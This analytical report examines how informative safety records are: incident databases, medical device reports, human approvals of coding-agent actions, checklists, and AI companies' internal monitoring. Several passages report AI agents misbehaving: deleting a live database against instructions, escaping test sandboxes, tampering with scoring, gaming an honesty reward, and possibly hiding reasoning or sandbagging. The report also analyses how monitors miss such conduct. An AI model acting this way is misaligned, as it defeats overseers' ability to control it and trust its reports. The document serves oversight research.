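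Broad categories can hide known differences between incidents. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from earlier researchers of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one with unexpected braking and the other with a misidentified stop sign. A database might label both as collisions that caused injury and attribute both to conditions unlike the vehicle's training data. An engineer who saw only those labels might look for a single fault.

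They recommend that reports name the exact version of the model and the system, list the agent's tools, and include any parts of the logs that are safe to share. Developers would keep the complete logs for investigators. This arrangement works only if the logs still exist when someone notices the harm. As of 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers arrange for no storage.

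### A registry that marks what it doesn't know

The Agent Incident Registry records missing evidence as missing. Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate reports about AI agents and merged duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation. If the source doesn't mention a guardrail, the guardrail field is marked "unknown" instead of "none", much as the AI Agent Index separates "none found" from "none".

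Under this policy, the agent's access to tools is recorded as unknown in all 487 records. The sources also lack information on how the system's controls performed in 390 of them (80%). Kumar and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about which controls work.

The registry also separates real harm from harm that someone only showed to be possible. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because there was no documented harm to customers. By contrast, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, which counts as real harm. The share of records with real harm depends almost entirely on how the event became public:

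| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack observed in use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

This pattern can create misleading comparisons. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about assistants. Autonomy may be dangerous, but these records are poor evidence for it because the two groups have different mixes of sources. Disclosures or demonstrations made up 76 of the 83 records about assistants, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the rates of real harm were 42% for assistants and 45% for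 fully autonomous agents.

The registry also can't show how often agents fail, because it doesn't count how often they were used. Suppose one agent has 20 reported incidents and another has 5. If the first carried out a million tasks and the second only 10,000, the second has 25 times as many reported incidents per task. Even that comparison assumes that people report the same share of each agent's failures. Publicity has a large effect on this registry too. None of the 75 records from a single research website involved real harm, and removing them from the 336 raises the share of harmful records from 24% to 31%.

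A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so Kumar and colleagues rightly don't report a kappa. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests than for measuring risk. For instance, it contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, while all 1,054 cases in the benchmark they compared it with involve an attack.

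### Reports on AI medical devices

Medical devices offer a better test, because manufacturers in the United States must legally report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. The table shows how often four fields were empty or marked "no information".

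| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts given with it add up to only 65%. Either way, the reports often omit the context in which a device failed. This matters because an AI system that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients.

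The field for the type of event was filled in, but it separated cases badly. Its values were malfunction (857 reports), injury (84) and death (2). Neither person who reported a death indicated that the device was responsible, and one later said outright that it wasn't. In one report filed as an injury, a heart scan analysis had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues suspect that reporters choose the value based on what happened to the patient, whether or not the device caused it.

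"Malfunction" covers an even wider range. In one such report, a user had put an expired test strip in a blood sugar monitor. In two others, a hospital monitoring system failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. The difference is obvious from the written descriptions, but someone who counts only the field's values won't see it.

Software could sort the descriptions, and *MADE* (2026) offers a benchmark for this task. But some of the benchmark's labels come from manufacturers, who may have an interest in how their devices look. Only one annotator appears to have labelled each report, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

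Some failures can't appear in a report about one patient. If a device gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of having a disease, it may be working properly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues describe a device that gives the same 80% to 100 patients, of whom only 30 have the disease. The device is clearly wrong, but someone would have to compare many patients to discover the error.

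Despite these problems, there is some evidence that device reports are informative as a group. Ren and colleagues followed 903 FDA-authorised AI devices, 43 of which were later recalled. They checked whether each device appeared in the FDA's database of reports or in safety notices from manufacturers in 18 European countries.

| Where problems appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
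| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| FDA database only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

A problem appeared in at least one source for 21 of the 43 recalled devices (49%) and 56 of the 860 others (6.5%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. This ratio probably overstates the reports' value as a warning. Reports can prompt a recall, and a safety notice may announce the same corrective action that the recall carries out. The researchers also counted every report up to August 2024, so some may have come after the recall. Widely used devices will attract more reports, and perhaps more scrutiny, than rarely used ones.

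An uninformative entry can also be a warning sign. Manufacturers recalled nine of the 18 devices that had at least one problem coded as "insufficient information", compared with 34 of the other 885 (4%). After adjusting for other factors, Ren and colleagues estimate that such devices had about three times the ordinary risk of recall, although the plausible range is from slightly below the ordinary risk to 13 times as high. An auditor should therefore treat a vague report as one of the values a record can take, like a blank approval field.

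### What official forms ask for

Regulators can demand evidence that journalists never see. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition sets a threshold for severity but puts a single death in the same class as a disaster that kills hundreds.

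The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more detail about causes. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, under which developers would report the chain of events behind an incident and a "root cause analysis", including the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them. The final code, published in July 2025, kept both requirements. These would help to distinguish between causes, provided developers keep the necessary logs and investigate honestly.

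California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The reporting system must collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require separate fields for severity or cause. The description could mention both, but a developer could meet the requirement with a few sentences that would fit several different failures.

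### When penalties produce too many reports

Under the Californian law, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Penalties give companies a reason to report, but they can also make the reports less informative. The economist Előd Takáts modeled this problem for banks' reports of suspected money laundering in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a criminal transaction, but pays only the cost of filing if it reports an innocent one. As fines rise, banks report transactions that are less and less suspicious, which makes it harder for investigators to identify the criminal ones.

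Suppose a bank has 100 transactions that each have a 50% chance of being criminal, 1,000 with a 4% chance and 5,000 with a 0.2% chance. On average, 100 of the 6,100 are criminal. Filing a report costs $50, so the bank reports a transaction whenever the chance that it is criminal, multiplied by the fine the bank expects for failing to report a crime, exceeds $50. Investigators can examine only 100 reports and have no way to rank the ones they receive.

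| Expected fine per unreported crime | Reports filed | Crimes reported | Crimes found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $5,000 | 1,100 | 90 | 8 |
| $50,000 | 6,100 | 100 | 2 |

With the highest fine, the bank reports every transaction, so a report is as uninformative as the "policy check" field that always read "passed".

The lowest fine leaves half the crimes unreported, so it isn't necessarily best. If investigators could examine all 1,100 reports, they would find 90 crimes under the middle fine instead of 50. The result also depends on the bank not telling investigators how suspicious each transaction is. If it told them honestly, they could start with the 100 most suspicious and lose nothing. But a bank that feared punishment for underrating a crime might mark everything as highly suspicious. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, though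 a fee could discourage a bank from reporting a borderline case that later proves serious.

Over-reporting and under-reporting both occur with AI. The manufacturer that reported its own analyst's mistake as a device injury may have been over-reporting. Under-reporting is harder to observe. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of doctors who find an AI triage tool useless and ignore it, so nobody files a report and the regulator never learns that the tool doesn't work. Agarwal and Nene expect the public AI databases to miss many incidents because submissions are voluntary and unrewarded.

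Under-reporting seems a more serious problem than over-reporting for now, because a regulator can sort through many reports later if they contain enough detail, but it can't recover an incident that nobody recorded. This could change if a broad legal definition and heavy fines led companies to report every complaint. A regulator could watch for this by comparing a random sample of the reports it receives with a random sample of the logged cases that companies chose not to report.

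## What records of human approval show

An entry such as "reviewed and approved by a person" records a judgement made before anyone knows how the case will turn out. Unlike incident reports, these entries cover both safe and unsafe cases, but approvals alone can't show whether reviewers treat the two differently.

### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Suppose the email company has a clerk approve each of 10,000 emails before its agent sends them, and 100 of the emails are addressed to the wrong customer. Two very different clerks could produce the same approval rate:

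| Clerk | Correct emails approved (of 9,900) | Misdirected emails approved (of 100) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 9,690 | 10 | 97% |
| Inattentive | 9,603 | 97 | 97% |

The attentive clerk stops 90 of the misdirected emails and the inattentive one stops 3. The inattentive clerk approves 97% of both kinds, so those approvals are no evidence that an email is correctly addressed. Since only 1% of the emails are misdirected, how a clerk handles them can change the overall approval rate by at most one percentage point. The company can use the overall rate to estimate roughly how often the clerk approves correct emails, but to learn how often the clerk approves misdirected ones, it needs emails it knows are misdirected, such as planted ones.

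### Approval rates for coding agents

Coding agents often ask programmers for permission before running a command or changing a file, and their developers have published some data on how users respond. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. When the agent presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time.

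The 97% approval rate may mean that many users click without thinking, as Anthropic infers, but careful users might also approve 97% of commands because most are routine. The plan figure shows that users are willing to reject plans, but it doesn't measure how well they detect unsafe ones either, since a programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly cautions that users may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not because they trust the agent more.

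The 97% also leaves out everything that users had told the agent not to ask about. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 43% of users of the command-line version have written rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have the same kind of rule. Codex users can also approve all actions of one type for a session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, so one click can cover many actions, as with Docker's persistent approvals.

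OpenAI and Anthropic now offer automated reviewers that replace most of these requests, but their approval rates are just as ambiguous. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval, and OpenAI's reviewer approved 713 of them. Trębacz and colleagues also report that it accepted 99.1% of requests that users had approved, which measures agreement with users who may have been careless. They therefore also tested it on artificial unsafe requests. It refused 90.3% of those in which an agent overstepped its instructions, which is much better evidence of safety than the 99.1% acceptance rate.

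Sometimes a record that looks like an approval involves no person. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that projects accepted 91.5% of the code changes proposed by Claude Code, but warns that where few changes get a review, a high acceptance rate means the agent accepted its own work.

Developers' own accounts suggest that many approvals get little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was true of 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% of the rest, so careful code review is a poor predictor of how someone handles permission requests. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve without close review (70% against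 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents.

### How often people approve unsafe actions

Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people approve unsafe requests, which the figures above do not show. In the largest, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

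Anthropic published this result while arguing that the automated reviewer should be the default. The testers had none of their own data at risk, and Anthropic didn't say how often they refused ordinary commands. If they refused 3% of them, as real users did, a refusal would be about 4.5 times as common for a dangerous command as for an ordinary one. An approval would have a likelihood ratio of 0.89, so it would barely lower the chance that a command was dangerous.

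The other two experiments also counted legitimate requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user has said that an outside auditor may see only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse. Other volunteers saw a full log of the earlier steps, or the same facts with a sentence explaining that the attachment contained raw data.

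In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The table includes the 34 participants who had to decide on every action.

| Experiment | Unsafe or excessive requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
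|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 55% | 92% | 0.60 |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 33% | 88% | 0.37 |
| Hossain and colleagues, explained consequence | 24% | 86% | 0.28 |
| Yan, every action | 40% | 94% | 0.43 |

These approvals are some evidence that a request is safe. If 1% of requests were unsafe, an approval with the short prompt would lower the chance that a request was unsafe to 0.6%, and an approval with the consequence explained would lower it to about 0.3%. Refusals were stronger evidence, with likelihood ratios of about 5 in Hossain's experiment and 10 in Yan's. But unsafe requests made up half of the total in one experiment and over a third in the other. Reviewers at work would probably see fewer of them and be less alert. The difference between the full log and the explained consequence could be due to chance.

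A logged approval can mean different things in different systems. Another 35 of Yan's participants first wrote standing rules for the assistant, and most of these rules told it to ask for approval. In this group, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people decided on every action. An investigator would have found a person's approval for 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, everyone the assistant asked agreed to let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but posed little danger.

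Many real approval prompts are even less helpful than the short one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in deployed products show one line with the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a command to run a setup script and thereby approves whatever code is inside it. It attributes 31 of 290 reported problems partly to prompts of this kind and 80 to automatic approval.

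### What happens when the AI's advice is wrong

Reviewers often approve a judgement, such as a diagnosis, instead of an action. An early experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), asked online workers to predict whether defendants awaiting trial would miss court or be arrested again. Seeing an algorithm's risk score improved the workers' predictions, but they did worse than the algorithm alone and couldn't reliably tell when it was wrong. The scores also affected their predictions differently for Black and white defendants. A record that a human made the final decision would have been accurate in every case without revealing any of these problems. The workers weren't judges, so the results may not apply to courts.

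Experts also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
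|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists caught fewer than half of the errors. The comparison is between right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without advice.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their leading diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other half. If both halves did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors given errors were right in about 62% of the cases with bad advice. They did better than the radiologists, perhaps because consulting the AI was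 optional; NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did so. This trial also had no group without advice.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger randomised trial that did measure pathologists with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the error in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the matches are weaker evidence of blind trust than they first appear. In the other 12, a correct diagnosis became incorrect. Across the trial, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with the AI's help, and 32 readings became less accurate.

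The AI was therefore a good assistant, but the pathologists' agreement was weak evidence that it was right. The published counts imply that they agreed with it in about 93% of readings where it was right and 78% where it was wrong. A pathologist's agreement would lower the estimated chance of an AI error only from 2.3% to 1.9%. People and AI systems may find the same cases difficult, in which case even a conscientious reviewer's second opinion adds little.

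Other experiments found less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts recorded their own estimate before seeing the AI's, and they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). The rate for wrong advice must be higher, because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI's responses and usually identified them when overseeing it.

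These results differ too much for any single figure to describe how reliable human review is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A company would therefore have to measure how reliable its own reviewers are.

### Ticked boxes in surgery

Surgical checklists are a famous example of how little a ticked box may reveal. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues introduced a checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Staff used it to confirm points such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

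Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used such checklists, and they reported using them in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number after it. The death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily have been chance.

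Defenders of the checklist replied that many Ontario teams probably weren't really using it. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that a checklist needs training, local leadership and time, none of which a government order provides. The hospitals in the 2009 study had trained their teams, yet Haynes and colleagues found that all six of the safety steps they measured took place for only 57% of patients, which makes Ontario's near-perfect reports look suspicious.

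The results may also differ because the 2009 study had no comparison group and so may have exaggerated the benefit, or because the Ontario result is compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about 20%. Under any of these explanations, a ticked box is poor evidence of safety. The records were false if Ontario's staff ticked boxes without doing the checks, and if staff did the checks but patients were no safer, the records were true but didn't indicate safety. Nearly every operation also had a completed checklist, so the field could not distinguish one operation from another.

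A more detailed record may make it easier to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. Van Klei and colleagues (2012) studied more than 25,000 operations at a Dutch hospital and looked at how fully staff had completed the surgical checklist. Patients with a complete checklist had less than half the adjusted odds of death of patients treated before the hospital introduced it, while those with a partial checklist had about the same odds as the earlier patients. Staff may complete fewer items in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway, so the checklist may not have caused the whole difference. An incomplete checklist could still be a useful warning for an auditor, whatever the cause.

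Records of reviewers' training have the same weakness as the ticked box. Thomas Loglisci's *Training Records and the Limits of Compliance Evidence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that they show who attended, when, and what the session covered, but not whether anyone applies it in daily work. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Their training records would have been identical, and bad advice still lowered their accuracy. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with. A company could test whether its training helps by giving the same planted errors to trained and untrained reviewers.

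### Fields that could make an approval informative

Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a person only "to check a box", without respecting that person's judgement. Adding fields to the log will not make those approvals informative. Where reviewers are free to refuse, the log could record, as well as the decision, how long they took, what they opened, what they changed and their reasons for any refusal.

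Time spent is the easiest of these to collect. Suppose the email company plants 100 misdirected emails among 1,000 correct ones, and splits its clerks' approvals by time:

| Decision | Misdirected emails (100) | Correct emails (1,000) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in under five seconds | 48 | 475 | 1.0 |
| Approved more slowly | 12 | 475 | 0.25 |
| Refused | 40 | 50 | 8 |

In this invented example, a quick approval leaves the odds of a misdirected email unchanged, while a slow one reduces them by three quarters. Real data might look different, because people may also take longer over difficult or suspicious cases. In Hossain's experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt, 39 with the full log and 33 with the explained consequence. The slowest group didn't make the fewest mistakes. The published results compare interfaces, but they don't compare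 quick and slow decisions within each interface, so they don't test whether recorded decision time helps tell safe cases from unsafe ones.

There is better evidence for recording how many requests the reviewer had already answered in the session, since Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after answering 50 requests. The log should also store exactly what the reviewer saw, because changing the interface more than halved unsafe approvals in Hossain's experiment.

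There is only indirect evidence on whether records of what reviewers opened can help tell safe cases from unsafe ones. In Wu's survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes said they less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. This finding links two reported habits but does not show whether either affects outcomes.

Edits are harder to fake, at least when they correct real errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The study shows that review helped, but not that heavily edited notes ended up safer than lightly edited ones. A note with no edits may have been perfect, and a heavily edited one may still omit something important, because reviewers find omissions harder to notice than mistakes on the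 page.

If reviewers recorded why they refused, analysts could separate "this exposes customer data" from "I prefer a different format" and get closer to a count of suspected dangers than a refusal rate alone allows. None of the experiments here tested whether recorded reasons predict outcomes. Reasons for approval would probably be less useful, since a reviewer in a hurry can paste the same sentence every time.

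A company could record the reviewer's own answer before revealing the AI's, as *Stuck on Suggestions* did, which would show whether agreement came from independent judgement or from deference. This takes reviewers longer, so the company might do it for only a random sample of cases. It would also need to retest any new field once staff are used to it, because a clerk who knows that managers check the time field can leave an email open for a minute without reading it.

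## What reviews inside AI companies show

When an AI company says its models are safe enough to use, it relies largely on its own records, such as transcripts of what the models did, flags from monitoring software and incident counts. Would those records look different if the models were more dangerous?

The email company could count how often a field took each value in safe and unsafe runs. Nobody can do this for a company's whole safety record, because each company has only one and nobody knows for certain how dangerous its models are. But we can still ask how likely the record would be if the models were safe and if they were unsafe. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned, meaning that it has harmful aims or habits its developer didn't intend. Suppose also that a well-behaved model has a 95% chance of getting through a year with no serious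 incident on record. If the company's monitoring has a 90% chance of exposing a misaligned model during that year, a clean record should lower the outsiders' estimate from 10% to about 1%. If that chance is only 30%, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

### How Anthropic monitors the agents it uses

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors the agents it uses internally. In offline monitoring, software checks transcripts of the agents' work for misbehaviour afterwards. Other controls act before any harm occurs, including sandboxes for some agents, classifiers that can block dangerous actions, and reviews of code changes. A single run may therefore leave a transcript, a monitor's verdict and a note of whether a person agreed with it.

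The appendix also covers tests of the offline monitors, as does a risk report Anthropic published in April. But even a very high detection rate on test transcripts wouldn't show whether the company would notice a dangerous model. Suppose software reads 80% of agents' runs and flags 90% of the dangerous ones it reads, and staff accept 75% of the correct flags. The company would recognise only 54% of dangerous runs, although it could truthfully report a detection rate of 90%.

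Monitoring at AI companies has had gaps in coverage. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's work on monitoring overlooked evaluations, the tests that it and its partners run on models. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, discusses unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a third gap. A filter that is off flags nothing, so its log looks the same whether the chats were harmless or dangerous.

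Staff have also rejected correct flags. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks with automatic scoring, called reinforcement learning environments, and uses software to flag tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. If the company had treated those dismissals as correct, it would have underestimated both the number of flawed tasks and the accuracy of its software.

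The reviewers were probably overloaded. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating practice tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, and it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems including loopholes, broken tasks and configuration errors.

The company has since extended offline monitoring to most other work its most advanced models do as agents inside the company. It has also deployed a classifier that stops an evaluation in real time if a model tries to break out of its test environment. Wider monitoring should increase the number of recorded incidents even if the models behave as before, so a higher count next year wouldn't by itself be evidence that the models had become more dangerous.

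### An incident that nobody noticed for seven months

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, and Anthropic began looking for similar cases of its own. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests, leaving the models connected to the internet.

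Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found these three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The company had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for the research organisation METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

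For about seven months, then, Anthropic's list of known incidents would have been the same if the January break-in had never happened. The transcript showed what the model had done, but nobody had looked at it with this question in mind.

In a follow-up letter, US Representative Greg Casar's office asked Anthropic which dates, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. These questions matter because a count of incidents means little unless we know where the company looked.

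After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is much better evidence than the first scan, but it mainly concerns one kind of harm. An agent that quietly sabotaged a colleague's code without going online might never have reached the second stage. The search found all four known incidents, but that is a weak test. The 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate starts at 51%, and even that is optimistic, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents and they came from evaluations built by the same partner. Staff could measure the detection rate better by adding a few hundred staged break-ins of different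 kinds to the transcripts.

### A model trained to misbehave

Anthropic has also come closer to directly testing whether its evaluations would give different results for a more dangerous model. Anthropic says researchers trained a model on 80 real practice tasks that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found could be cheated on, then tested it in simulated situations, some drawing on recent security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own scoring and give advice on building biological weapons if that satisfied a grader.

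The researchers ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The simulations therefore distinguish at least one dangerous model from several less dangerous ones, and good results are some evidence that a model doesn't have this particular problem.

But the comparison included only one flawed model, which had a strong tendency to seek high scores and did so quite openly. A model that recognised the simulations and behaved well in them might get the same results as a safe one. The comparison also tested the evaluations, not the monitoring of everyday work, so it doesn't show how long such a model could have worked inside the company before anyone noticed.

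There is one natural example of an oversight record changing in response to a problem during training. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company took both behaviors as signs of cheating, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

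Training can also make such signs harder to see. Anthropic found that some training runs had rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their reasoning because of configuration errors. It tries to avoid this because a model could learn to hide its real reasoning, which would make a monitor that reads the reasoning less able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

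The August report contains an argument, built from several claims, that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One claim is that it is "very unlikely" that the models have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence:

| Line of evidence | How likely hidden misalignment is on this evidence |
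|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to cause problems | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of these models' alignment | Unlikely |

Like the fields in a log, these arguments count fully as separate evidence only if they are independent. Four independent arguments that each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three would together cut them by a factor of 81. If all four depended on the models not recognising when they were being tested, the true factor could be closer to three. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

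In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on 20 October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

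If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan without getting caught, it doesn't matter much whether its good behaviour is genuine. This argument from limited capabilities will stop working once models become capable enough, and the record of their behaviour might not change when that happens. It also assumes that the company knows what its models can do. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, for instance if they underperform on purpose.

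The reviewers doubt their own methods, so outsiders can also conclude less from their agreement. If METR would probably have called even a considerably higher risk low, its agreement should reassure us only slightly. The criticisms of Anthropic's evidence are more informative, since we wouldn't expect them from a reviewer that approves everything.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight." They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's account of its monitoring rather than the transcripts themselves. The internal version included examples that the public one left out, and these led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from the company and says none affected its conclusions.

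Anthropic also took the unusual step of asking Claude to review the misalignment assessment, a record about Claude itself. According to The Next Web, Claude took 24 minutes, began by pointing out its conflict of interest, and called the section candid and largely faithful. But it judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment, when it could have described the incident in abstract terms.

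Claude also criticized the repeated failures of a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training. Some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has seen a test in training may do well on it without behaving well elsewhere, so good results could be less informative.

Anthropic published Claude's criticisms and called them fair. They are more credible than Claude's praise because a model trying to make itself look safe would have had little reason to write them. Claude also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the official risk level, which readers couldn't have learned from the level alone.

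### A threshold recorded as not crossed

A separate part of the risk reports covers whether AI could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this part of Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

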